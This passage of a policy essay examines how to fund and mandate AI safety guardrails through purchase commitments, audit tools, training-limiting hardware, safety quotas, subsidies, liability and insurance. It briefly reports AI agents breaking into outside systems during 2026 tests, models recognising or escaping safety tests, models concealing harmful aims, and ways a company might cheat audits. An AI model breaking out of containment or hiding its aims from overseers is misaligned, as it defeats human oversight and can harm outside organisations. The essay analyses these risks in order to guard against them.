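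The sponsor pays nothing if the project fails, so a $160 million promise to this developer costs $40 million on average, the same as a grant. As with a prize, the sponsor doesn't have to judge the developer's chances, but it must keep the full $160 million in reserve.

### The vaccine commitment

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, describe it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. A firm that promised 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the expected need, secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million.

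The firm collected that money as an extra $3.50 on roughly its first 64 million doses, so it earned $7 a dose at first and $3.50 later. Tying the money to capacity was important because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a single manufacturer could have run a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

Supply to the poorer countries in the scheme rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), an independent evaluation for Gavi, the alliance that ran the scheme. By early 2020, more than 150 million children had received a vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

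The vaccines saved those lives, but people disagree about how much of that was due to the commitment. One vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and others that covered the strains common in poor countries were already in late trials when donors made their pledge. A critique published by Healthy Skepticism concludes that the scheme was just an advance order for finished products and didn't test the original idea. Gavi's evaluators found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines. The third vaccine to qualify, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived five years later than planned. GSK and Pfizer, the first two suppliers, invested about $500 million in capacity, but had planned at least part of that beforehand.

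There is a better case that the commitment sped up supply. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. Gavi's evaluators also found faster adoption than for three other vaccines, including rotavirus, but thought that demand might have been high anyway because pneumococcus kills so many children.

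Kremer and colleagues admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment, but argue that even a small chance that it sped up vaccination would justify it. The $1.5 billion comes to about $125 for each of the 12 million healthy years gained, excluding the base price of the doses. If the commitment caused only a tenth of that gain, the figure would be $1,250, which is still cheap by the standards of rich countries' health services.

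Critics also think donors overpaid. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, calculates that 82 percent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and adds that shortages from 2012 to 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one firm would probably have taken less than $3.50, since both later stayed in at $2.90. But donors didn't know that in advance, and Kremer's group calculates that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that the firms would refuse. The same reasoning applies to a guardrail whose benefits far exceed its cost, because a sponsor loses more by offering too little than by overpaying somewhat.

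### The carbon-removal commitment

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers, has used the idea for a technology further from the market. It launched in 2022 to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030, hoping that a guaranteed customer would draw companies into taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it permanently. In June, Frontier announced in *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) that the total had reached $1.8 billion. The buyers in the new round include Google and Anthropic.

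By October 2026 Frontier had contracted to buy 1,835,427 tons for $679 million, and suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 percent, according to Frontier's *Progress* (2026). Deliveries are growing fast, with more than two thirds of them made since November 2025. Many contracts have years to run. For example, a $44.2 million contract with the Canadian company NULIFE covers 122,000 tons between 2026 and 2030 (Frontier, 2025). But Frontier warns that suppliers may never deliver some of the promised tons.

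Most of the larger deals are "offtakes", binding contracts to pay an agreed price for each ton the supplier delivers. Frontier also pays some young companies in advance (push funding) because a start-up can't build its first plant with money it will receive three years later.

Frontier says the field has grown from about a dozen companies to hundreds, but other buyers and new government policies have also contributed. Prices have not clearly fallen. Contracts signed since November 2025 average about $415 a ton, compared with about $363 for all earlier ones, though the mix of technologies may explain the difference.

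Two of Frontier's lessons carry over to AI. Frontier negotiates with each supplier rather than paying anyone who meets a published standard, so it has had to vet more than 500 companies. An AI commitment run the same way would do little to relieve the shortage of people who can judge safety proposals. Frontier also expects lasting demand to come from governments, and now favours projects in places where a law is likely to create customers by the time its contracts end. Guardrails that companies don't want to buy would also need governments to create demand.

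### A promise to buy audit tools

A company with a closed model won't hand over its weights to an auditor, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the company could then train the model to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, says outsiders need deep but secure access to check a company's safety claims.

A working example already exists. In August 2026, AVERI, an organisation that develops AI audits, tested Google's Gemini without access to its weights, using questions that Google could not see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. AVERI still had to trust Google to carry out some of the steps, and nobody published a safety score. A sponsor could promise to buy tools that remove the need for that trust, run on any large company's systems and stay below a set cost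 per audit.

The buyers would be frontier companies or their auditors. Illinois has passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026), so some demand is coming. If eight companies used a tool for five years, the developer in the earlier example would need a profit of $4 million a year from each, which is what Anthropic spent on compute every two hours in the first half of 2026.

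Price is therefore unlikely to stop a company from buying. A subsidy won't persuade a company that fears what an audit would find, and a company legally required to have an audit can easily afford the tool. A purchase commitment would be most useful when tool developers expect a legal requirement but can't yet count on it. It would also protect a small developer from hold-up, in which a few very large customers force down the price after the developer has spent its money.

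Testing the tools is harder than finding money for them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says there is no healthy market of independent verifiers today and that one may not emerge. It proposes that government examiners do the work first and always keep a share of it, so that they can check private verifiers' results. The natural judge in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Its staff could plant known faults in a model and see whether an auditor using the tool finds them. A second team, playing a dishonest company, could try to read the audit questions or secretly swap in a safer model.

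The standard should last more than a year if it covers how an audit is carried out. Audits of much stronger models will still need to hide the test questions from the company and the model's weights from the auditor. A fixed set of questions would go out of date quickly, so the sponsor should buy the auditing tool and leave auditors to write new questions.

### A promise to buy devices that block training

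Delaney's candidate for an advance market commitment is the device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones.

The simplest design relies on the difference in traffic between training a model and serving it to users. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging the results of their calculations, while a much smaller group of chips can answer users' questions almost alone, sending out little more than text. The design, described in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, places a limiter on the connection between each group, such as a rack of 72 chips, and the rest of the data centre. The limit leaves enough capacity to serve a model but too little for the groups to train one together efficiently. Experiments on AI chips described in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the principle,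 and engineers elsewhere have built a prototype limiter.

If a sponsor promised to buy 10,000 devices, one for each rack, the developer would need a profit of $16,000 on each to reach $160 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the price of a rack-scale AI system at more than $3 million, so that profit would add about half a percent to the cost of a rack. The limit on what the data centre could do would cost its owner far more than the device would.

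For that reason, almost no company would buy one unless a law or an agreement with rivals required it, and no such agreement exists. The sponsor could store the devices until governments wanted them, but the stock might be obsolete by then. The sponsor would do better to pay some of the money for devices that pass a test and the rest for devices working in a real data centre. Governments could begin with data centres they own.

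The judge would have to convince parties that distrust each other. An American laboratory's approval might not persuade the Chinese government, and each side would have reason to try to bypass its own devices. IFP proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use their chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others. A purchase commitment could use the same kind of contest to decide which devices qualify.

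This standard would become outdated much sooner than one for audit tools. A fixed limit in gigabits per second would be useless once someone finds a way to train with less communication, or once a single rack can train a dangerous model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says that its checks would work today but could weaken as development methods change. The sponsor could instead require that a device slow training by a factor of, say, 100, even when a hostile team uses the best methods known on the day of the test. That requirement would stay relevant, but the device's developer would bear the risk that other people's discoveries make it fail the test.

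A fair compromise is to fix the test when a developer signs up, honour it for two years and keep part of the fund for improved guardrails. The vaccine scheme also held money back for later entrants. Kremer and colleagues warn that when a product is far from ready, holding money back weakens the reward for the first developer to succeed, so the fund would have to be larger.

It isn't yet clear that anyone can meet a demanding version of the standard. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds further safeguards, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and recalculating a sample of their outputs, but its author knew of no prototype that reached the required levels. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) offers a more hopeful assessment that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years with serious effort.

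### Methods that anyone can copy

A vaccine suits a purchase commitment because its maker sells it by the dose and buyers can't copy the doses, so the sponsor can count units and pay for each. The devices have the same advantage. Audit software is easier to copy, but customers may keep paying for updates, support and a trusted operator.

A new training method that makes models safer has none of these protections, because rivals can copy it once its inventors publish it. If the inventors keep it secret, customers can't judge whether it works without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they may not need to pay. A patent would help only if the inventors could discover which companies were using the method in their closed training systems, and it would discourage the copying that makes a safety method valuable to everyone.

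A sponsor could pay the inventors each time a company proves that it has trained a model with the method. That would reward adoption but require access to training records, and a company might adopt the method in name only. Paying once, on condition that the inventors publish everything, is usually simpler, but it makes the commitment a prize again. Anyone can copy a filter's code too, but a filter needs regular updates because attackers keep finding ways past it. A sponsor could therefore promise to subsidise a maintained filtering service that withstands a fresh set of attacks every few months.

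Even for products that companies can buy, the sponsor shouldn't cover the whole price. When a product is still far from ready, Kremer and colleagues recommend that buyers pay part of the price, as a test of whether they want it. Without that test, a sponsor could buy thousands of guardrails that meet every technical requirement but that no engineer would use.

### Governments as customers

A government can create demand without a special fund by changing what it requires of products it already buys. On May 11, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent President Trump a letter proposing that federal contracts depend on a safety review. Before releasing a model, a company would have to complete an evaluation and receive a "greenlight." CAISI would develop the methods. The review would cover cyberattack capabilities and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive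 weapons, and the letter lists further dangers for consideration.

The proposal would cover only developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous year or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The organisation prefers dollar thresholds because a threshold based on one model's characteristics could soon be out of date, a problem that a purchase commitment also faces. In the letter, the organisation also asks the Commerce Department to explore how to build a marketplace for outside verifiers.

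Such a rule would apply to all the large suppliers at once, so a company that waited for its review would lose less ground to rivals that also wanted federal contracts. It would also reward any guardrail that helped a model pass, whoever invented it. But the rule can influence a company only as much as the contracts are worth to it. If federal work brings a company $50 million a year in profit and the review delays a release that would have earned $200 million, the company will give up the contracts, though it might stay for the prestige or because other customers had begun to ask for the same approval.

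The reviewers would need more staff too. *Check Before Launch*, from Third Way, another Washington think tank, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls that too little for reliable testing. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year. A hurried review could be worse than none if buyers took the greenlight as proof of safety.

CAISI already reviews models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements, according to The Star's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). In June, Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for checking models before release. Neither the agreements nor the order makes a review a condition of federal contracts.

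Governments make little use of this power in their ordinary contracts. FAS, a science policy group, analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of their provisions were boilerplate and 3.0 percent addressed cybersecurity. Some of the contracts last a decade or more. An agency that signs one that long should require a new evaluation for each major model, because a certificate from the first year would be little evidence about the system in use in the fifth.

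### What funders have paid for so far

No funder appears to have funded an advance market commitment for AI guardrails. Delaney's plan is a suggestion in an essay. Existing money for the same hardware comes as grants, including the $2 million to $10 million offered in Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. IFP wants a public-private consortium to fund prototypes, shared test equipment, prizes and a pilot data centre, but its plan doesn't include a promise to buy devices in bulk.

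The absence of such a promise is better explained by the products not being ready than by cost alone. A $160 million promise would tie up less than 9 percent of what philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026, and Google and Anthropic already know this kind of promise from buying carbon removal. But by IFP's account, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, and the devices are too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. A review for Gavi of the vaccine scheme likewise concluded that complex products at an early stage probably need several incentives together.

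For the devices, a sponsor should therefore pay for prototypes and hostile testing first, and promise to buy in bulk only once a design has survived. Audit tools are closer to being ready for such a promise, because AVERI has shown that a double-blind test can work and Illinois has given companies a reason to need an audit. A modest commitment to pay for audits, perhaps the first 20 that meet a published standard, would be a cheap way to find out whether developers respond.

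## Can law make companies pay for guardrails?

A promise to buy guardrails achieves little if companies don't want them. A law can give companies a reason to want them by setting the share of a budget that goes to safety, changing the cost of safety work, banning companies from running models that fail a test, or making companies pay for the harm their models cause.

### A fixed share for safety

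The best-known proposal for a spending quota is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. That money would pay for more than guardrails, because the paper's research list includes defences against AI-enabled influence campaigns, cyberattacks and biological threats.

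With a quota, the regulator doesn't have to choose among research methods. In Gan's model, a regulator must commit to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Committing early had little downside unless safety work also advanced capability. A quota also applies to every company, so one that complies falls less far behind its rivals.

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in the July week for which it published figures, so a rule requiring a third would mean more than five times as much. If the rule took effect overnight, companies would bid for the same few experienced safety researchers, and much of the money would go into higher pay. Legislators could reduce this problem by raising the required share in steps.

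The main objection to requiring companies to spend a third of their research budget on safety is that they could meet the quota by relabelling their spending. Suppose a company spends 100 on research, with 6 going to work meant only for safety, 64 to work meant only for capability, and 30 to work that serves both, such as training a model on human ratings. Counting the mixed work as safety instead of capability would raise its safety share from 6 to 36 percent, which meets the quota without changing any experiments. The company could also move 82 of its other spending from "research" to "product development", leaving a research budget of 18, of which the 6 for safety is a third.

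An auditor can catch a shrinking total by comparing it with the company's accounts. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job trains a model or serves users. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and honest safety research can improve capability too. Counting all mixed work as capability, as Anthropic does, closes most of the loophole, but it also gives companies less reason to look for methods that make a product both safer and better.

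A quota doesn't specify where the extra safety compute comes from. In Gan's model, a company can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays stronger models. In the baseline case, taking it from customers and weighting it towards the early months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have had during the takeoff period. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. But if a company already devotes little of its compute to customers, customers lose less service when the safety compute comes from capability research.

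The regulator in this model controls how the company divides all its compute. A law that fixed only the safety share would let companies speed up in response. In Gan's other model, racing labs lose part of the benefit of a 25 percent safety share this way. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares for both customers and safety. If customers had to get at least 45 percent of compute and safety at least 25 percent, capability research could use no more than 30 percent.

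### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI set itself a quota in July 2023, when it promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that the team never got close to that. A half-dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team was still far below 20 percent. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

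According to one source, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. By Gan's reasoning, the last option would have been the least useful, because safety knowledge gained early protects every later model.

The promise also referred to a fixed amount of compute, so OpenAI could have kept it while safety's share of its compute shrank. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, 20 percent of what it had in July 2023 would be only 1.25 percent of the total four years later.

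The team, which had about 25 members at the end, depended heavily on one person's influence. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and Kahn's sources said only Ilya Sutskever, the other co-leader, had enough standing to win the team a larger share. Sutskever stopped working at the company after voting to remove its chief executive in November 2023. Most sources said the shortages then got worse, though one said they had existed from the start. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

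A legal quota would need a yearly schedule, a clear definition of the total and an outside auditor, none of which this pledge had. It would also need a penalty large enough that the company's leaders would rather give up the chips than incur it.

### When cheaper computing makes a race safer

A government can let companies set their own budgets and change the prices they face. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what happens to safety when compute becomes cheaper or dearer. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, but a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. Two formulas describe what the compute produces:

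performance = B × P^β

safety = A × S^α / performance^θ

where

- P and S are the compute that goes to performance and to safety;
- safety is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, so 9 means nine to one;
- A and B are the productivity of each kind of work, and α and β show how fast the results grow with more compute;
- θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

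If a subsidy lets a company use four times as much compute for both purposes, its safety odds change by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). The table starts from odds of nine to one and sets α and β to 0.5.

| θ | Odds of safety after the subsidy | Company's chance of causing a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | Falls from 10% to 7.3% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | Stays at 10% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | Rises from 10% to 18.2% |

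These figures assume the company doesn't change how it splits its compute. When Jensen and colleagues let two identical companies choose how much compute to buy and how to split it, they found the same threshold, θ = α/β. More expensive compute makes the race safer when θ is above this threshold, because companies cut back on performance more than on safety, while cheaper compute makes it safer when θ is below.

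It is unclear whether frontier models get harder to make safe as their performance improves. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, an encouraging sign for cheap compute. But a model's ability to recognise a safety test, or break out of one, suggests that safety does get harder. Subsidising AI computing in general is therefore a gamble as a way to improve safety.

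Subsidising a single company can also lower or raise the risk of disaster. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings that risk close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety, but a smaller one can intensify the race. Jensen and colleagues tested a subsidy that halved a company's compute price and didn't consider it extreme. At Anthropic's spending rate in the first half of 2026, that would cost about $9 billion a year, nearly five times what philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. A subsidy large enough to shut out rivals would also give one company control of the technology, a danger the model leaves out.

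Giving a compute subsidy to the most careful company isn't always the safer choice. When a careful company gets cheap compute, a careless rival cuts corners to keep up. If the careless company gets the subsidy instead, it has a more comfortable lead and can do more safety work, while the careful company cuts fewer corners to catch up.

Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the careful company is always better only if that company thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rivals do, and only if nobody but the winner of the race can cause a disaster. The second condition looks doubtful because in 2026 agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

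The model has no new entrants and only one round of decisions, and its claims rest on many numerical tests instead of a general proof. It is better evidence for caution about broad subsidies than for choosing a particular company to subsidise.

### Tax credits and levies

A tax credit for safety research alone lowers the price of safety compute but not of compute used to improve performance. However, it also pays for research that companies would have done anyway. If a company spends $10 million on safety and a 50 percent credit persuades it to spend $14 million, the government pays $7 million for $4 million of additional research. The company can use the $5 million credited for its original spending to train a stronger model. If the credit covers only spending above last year's level, the same increase costs the government $2 million, though the company's incentive is smaller in later years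 because each increase raises the baseline for the next.

A credit also lets a company earn money by relabelling its projects. It does nothing for a company with no tax bill, unless the government pays the credit in cash. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a company gets cheaper compute in return for a promised level of safety. Such contracts would reward a company for the safety it achieves rather than for how it labels its projects, but someone would have to measure that safety.

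A levy avoids some of these problems because the government can spend the proceeds on researchers outside the companies. Gan notes that Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. A 1 percent levy on compute spending would have raised about $90 million from Anthropic in the first half of 2026. At that pace, Anthropic alone would pay about $180 million a year, about a tenth of what philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026.

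A levy of 1 percent would hardly slow anyone down, so its benefit would come from the research it paid for. A much larger levy would change the race, for better or worse depending on θ. Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier model by Han and co-authors, in which taxes on unsafe development could hold back useful innovation but subsidies for safe development did not. Companies could also move their data centres to countries without the levy, and governments that want a share of the industry have reason to let them.

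### Duties to test and contain

A government can also require a result, for example by barring a company from running an agent until the company has shown that the agent can't escape from its test environment. The company would then have to buy, borrow or invent a way to show that, which creates demand for any method that works. In Tsoy's model of everyday errors, minimum standards raised safety investment, though strict ones reduced profits and could drive a provider out of the market.

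A duty to publish a safety plan creates much less demand, because a company can comply by describing the methods it already has. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025. They add that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of it into law. The main rules differ in how much they require.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Penalty |
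|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | For the most powerful models: testing, including simulated attacks; reducing serious risks; reporting incidents; security | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15M, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier companies | Publishing a safety framework and following it; reports on new models; reporting critical incidents | Up to $1M per violation |
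| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which signed voluntarily | Four layers of safety controls and audits | None |

The European law creates the most demand for new guardrails because it requires companies to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with $40 billion in yearly sales could be fined $1.2 billion, which is enough to justify a large research programme if the company thinks enforcement is likely.

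The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. This gap matters because the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests. Some lawyers argue that, because of the exemption, the Act doesn't cover such incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission nevertheless planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within the month. If the Commission can't act on failures during testing, the law will create more demand for guardrails on products than for secure test environments.

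California's law, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A company must follow the framework it publishes, so outsiders can hold it to its promises, but it has a reason to promise only what it can easily do. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic spent on compute about every half hour in the first half of 2026. Bad publicity probably worries such a company more than the fine.

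The six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. Gan notes that it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and concludes that their audits may increase safety effort but leave each company with as much to gain from speed as before. The accord could still create some demand for auditing tools. The government could increase that demand by making a successful audit a condition of federal contracts.

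Legislators cannot usefully require a test that nobody knows how to run. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence leaves society exposed. A law can require an outcome and let companies choose the method, but someone then has to judge whether a company has achieved that outcome.

### Paying private regulators

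In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private firms to check that AI companies meet them. Each AI company must hire one of these private regulators. Proponents hope the regulators will compete to develop better tests, which would bring private money into guardrail research.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies how the government should pay regulators. In its model, a careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a cheap one and catches 60 percent of unsafe companies, while a cheap one catches none. AI companies can see how careful their regulator is before they decide how safe to be. Over time, regulators and companies copy the peers who earn the most.

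Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator 1.2 only for catching an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the regulator gets 1.2 by default but must return it if the government discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. The table gives the regulator's average profit.

| AI companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, cheap regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, cheap regulator |
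|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. Companies behave well under a careful regulator, so the regulator finds nothing and earns no bounty. Regulators learn to save the cost of being careful, companies notice, and both end up acting as if the market didn't exist. With the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator earns 0.2 in the same situation and a cheap one earns nothing, so regulators do better by being careful.

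This isn't an argument against OpenAI's bounties for breaking its safeguards, because those testers risk only some of their time. A private regulator has to maintain staff and tools year-round, even in years when companies comply because it is watching.

The vigilant incentive also has flaws. When every company is always safe, a cheap regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators become complacent and unsafe companies return. A payment that is too generous keeps regulators strict even where the danger is small and delay does more harm than good. Still, Bova and colleagues found that the market balanced these two errors better than direct government regulation when the size of the danger was uncertain.

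The scheme depends on the government finding out what the regulators missed. It might discover a badly run test by repeating it, but it could easily overlook a harmful aim that a model conceals for years. If the first sign of the failure is a catastrophe, taking back a fee won't help. The government would therefore still need its own testers with access to the models.

### Damages larger than the company

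If liability law makes a company pay for the harm its models cause, the company has a reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent that harm, and a regulator doesn't need to know which guardrail works. This works well when courts can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it.

Legal liability gives a company too little reason to pay for guardrails when the potential harm exceeds its assets. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model will cause $5 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. A guardrail that halves the chance is worth $25 billion to society but only $5 billion to the developer, because even a perfect court can't make the developer lose more than it is worth.

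In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examined whether frontier companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Using mid-2025 figures, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases because they would have depended on investors for more money after a disaster.

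That conclusion is out of date for Anthropic, which had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments by June 2026 and could pay $20 billion from that. Liability can therefore give the richest companies a full financial incentive to prevent accidents that would cost a few billion dollars. Limited assets still weaken that incentive for smaller developers and for the largest catastrophes.

Courts also have trouble with harm that appears decades later or that many systems cause together. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Trout explains that courts usually judge this by comparing the company with the rest of its industry, so if every company neglects the same guardrail, all may escape liability. Under strict liability, a company pays however careful it was, so it still has an incentive to do better than its rivals. Trout has argued for applying strict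 liability to a narrow group of catastrophic accidents, with a cap on the total owed.

### One insurer for the whole industry

Insurance can make companies less careful, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can offset it by inspecting customers, making them pay part of each loss, charging risky ones more, or refusing to cover them. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

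Insurers have a mixed record of preventing harm. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. But some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients keep damaging evidence out of court, which reduces claims without preventing harm. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it can make firms more careless about small, frequent spills but more careful about catastrophic leaks.

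Spillovers discourage a single AI company from funding guardrail research, but an insurer might fund it because the insurer benefits when the research also helps its other customers. In the earlier example, a guardrail costs 10 and saves each company 5 in lawsuits and other losses. If three companies would use it and each has a different insurer, no insurer will pay 10 to save 5 in claims. One insurer covering all three would save 15, so it would fund the research and give it to every customer.

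The calculation still depends on liability. If courts made each company pay only 2, the shared insurer would save only 6, so it would refuse to spend 10. Insurance can combine companies' existing incentives, but it can't make up for damages that courts wouldn't award.

Trout takes the nuclear industry as a model. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators realised that one careless plant could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect plants and share good practice, and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. The mutual covers only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. Sceptics can reply that operators already had liability insurance from another insurer when the accident happened. Trout thinks mutuals do better because their customers keep the savings from fewer accidents, but public regulators also supervised the plants, so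 improvements in safety can't all be credited to the mutual.

### The conditions for an insurance mandate

Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a law, because overconfident companies buy too little insurance and insurers avoid risks they can't price.

| Feature | A mandate likely to achieve little | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and users of AI | A few companies at the frontier |
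| Harm covered | Mostly small accidents, with catastrophes excluded | Named catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure |
| Amount of cover | About $100M | $2B or more |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a company's own subsidiary | An outside insurer with a high financial rating |

With small policies, insurers could compete on price, wait for accidents and adjust their premiums later. If a single accident could cost $2 billion, waiting would be too expensive, so the insurer would have to study the danger in advance. The ban on subsidiaries prevents a rich company from insuring itself, since self-insurance would not change its incentives.

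Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of that amount each year. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which is what Anthropic spent on compute in two to four days in the first half of 2026. Frontier companies could afford this, but Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million of cover. The government could therefore encourage the companies to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover through a joint pool if the companies don't form one.

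The mutual could pay for tests of dangerous capabilities and research on controlling untrustworthy agents, since both would reduce claims over its customers' existing products. Trout doesn't expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI. Those projects would still need grants or public money.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell which AI company is riskier. Trout concedes that this will be hard, but replies that an insurer could still charge a company more as it deploys more systems, and could refuse cover until it adopts a known protection. Insurers have priced dangers they recognised, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, but failed to price those they had not imagined, such as the scale of the September 11 attacks or the long business closures during Covid-19. A hidden aim in an AI system could be either kind of danger, depending on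 whether anyone has thought to look for it.

A more basic limit is that the insurer's loss is capped too. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion loses the same amount whether the damage reaches $50 billion or $5 trillion, so it has no more financial reason than a bankrupt company to prevent the extra damage. Trout accepts that insurance would do little about companies' limited assets, and expects the main benefits to come from shared research, common standards and insurers' more cautious judgment of risk. No insurer can pay claims after human extinction, though preventing smaller disasters may also help to prevent larger ones.

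An insurer owned by the leading AI companies would also need outside supervision. Under a negligence rule, it could reduce claims by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive. The insurer could also make cover expensive for new competitors, and a public regulator would have to watch for this. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and stands to gain if more companies need it, although it didn't finance the research.

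### What insurers cover now

At the start of 2026, the insurance market looked very little like this proposal. Brokers generally expected existing policies to cover everyday AI errors, such as a chatbot's false advice, according to Trout. Catastrophes were less well covered, because standard policies exclude nuclear harm, acts of war and failures of critical infrastructure, and limit what the insurer pays for any single claim.

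Even insurance for everyday errors was becoming less certain. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. Specialist firms such as Armilla AI and Trout's employer, and large insurers such as Munich Re, had begun to sell separate AI cover, but only for small and medium-sized product accidents. Customers already punish companies for many of those accidents, so this insurance does least to strengthen incentives where they are weakest.

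The break-ins of 2026 gave insurers examples of what agents can do, but insurers normally set prices using a long record of losses, and a handful of incidents is too few. Cyber insurance suggests that even a longer record may not be enough. Insurers began with small policies and many exclusions, and decades later most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, even though customers want more cover.

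## How can a funder avoid paying for capability or for appearances?

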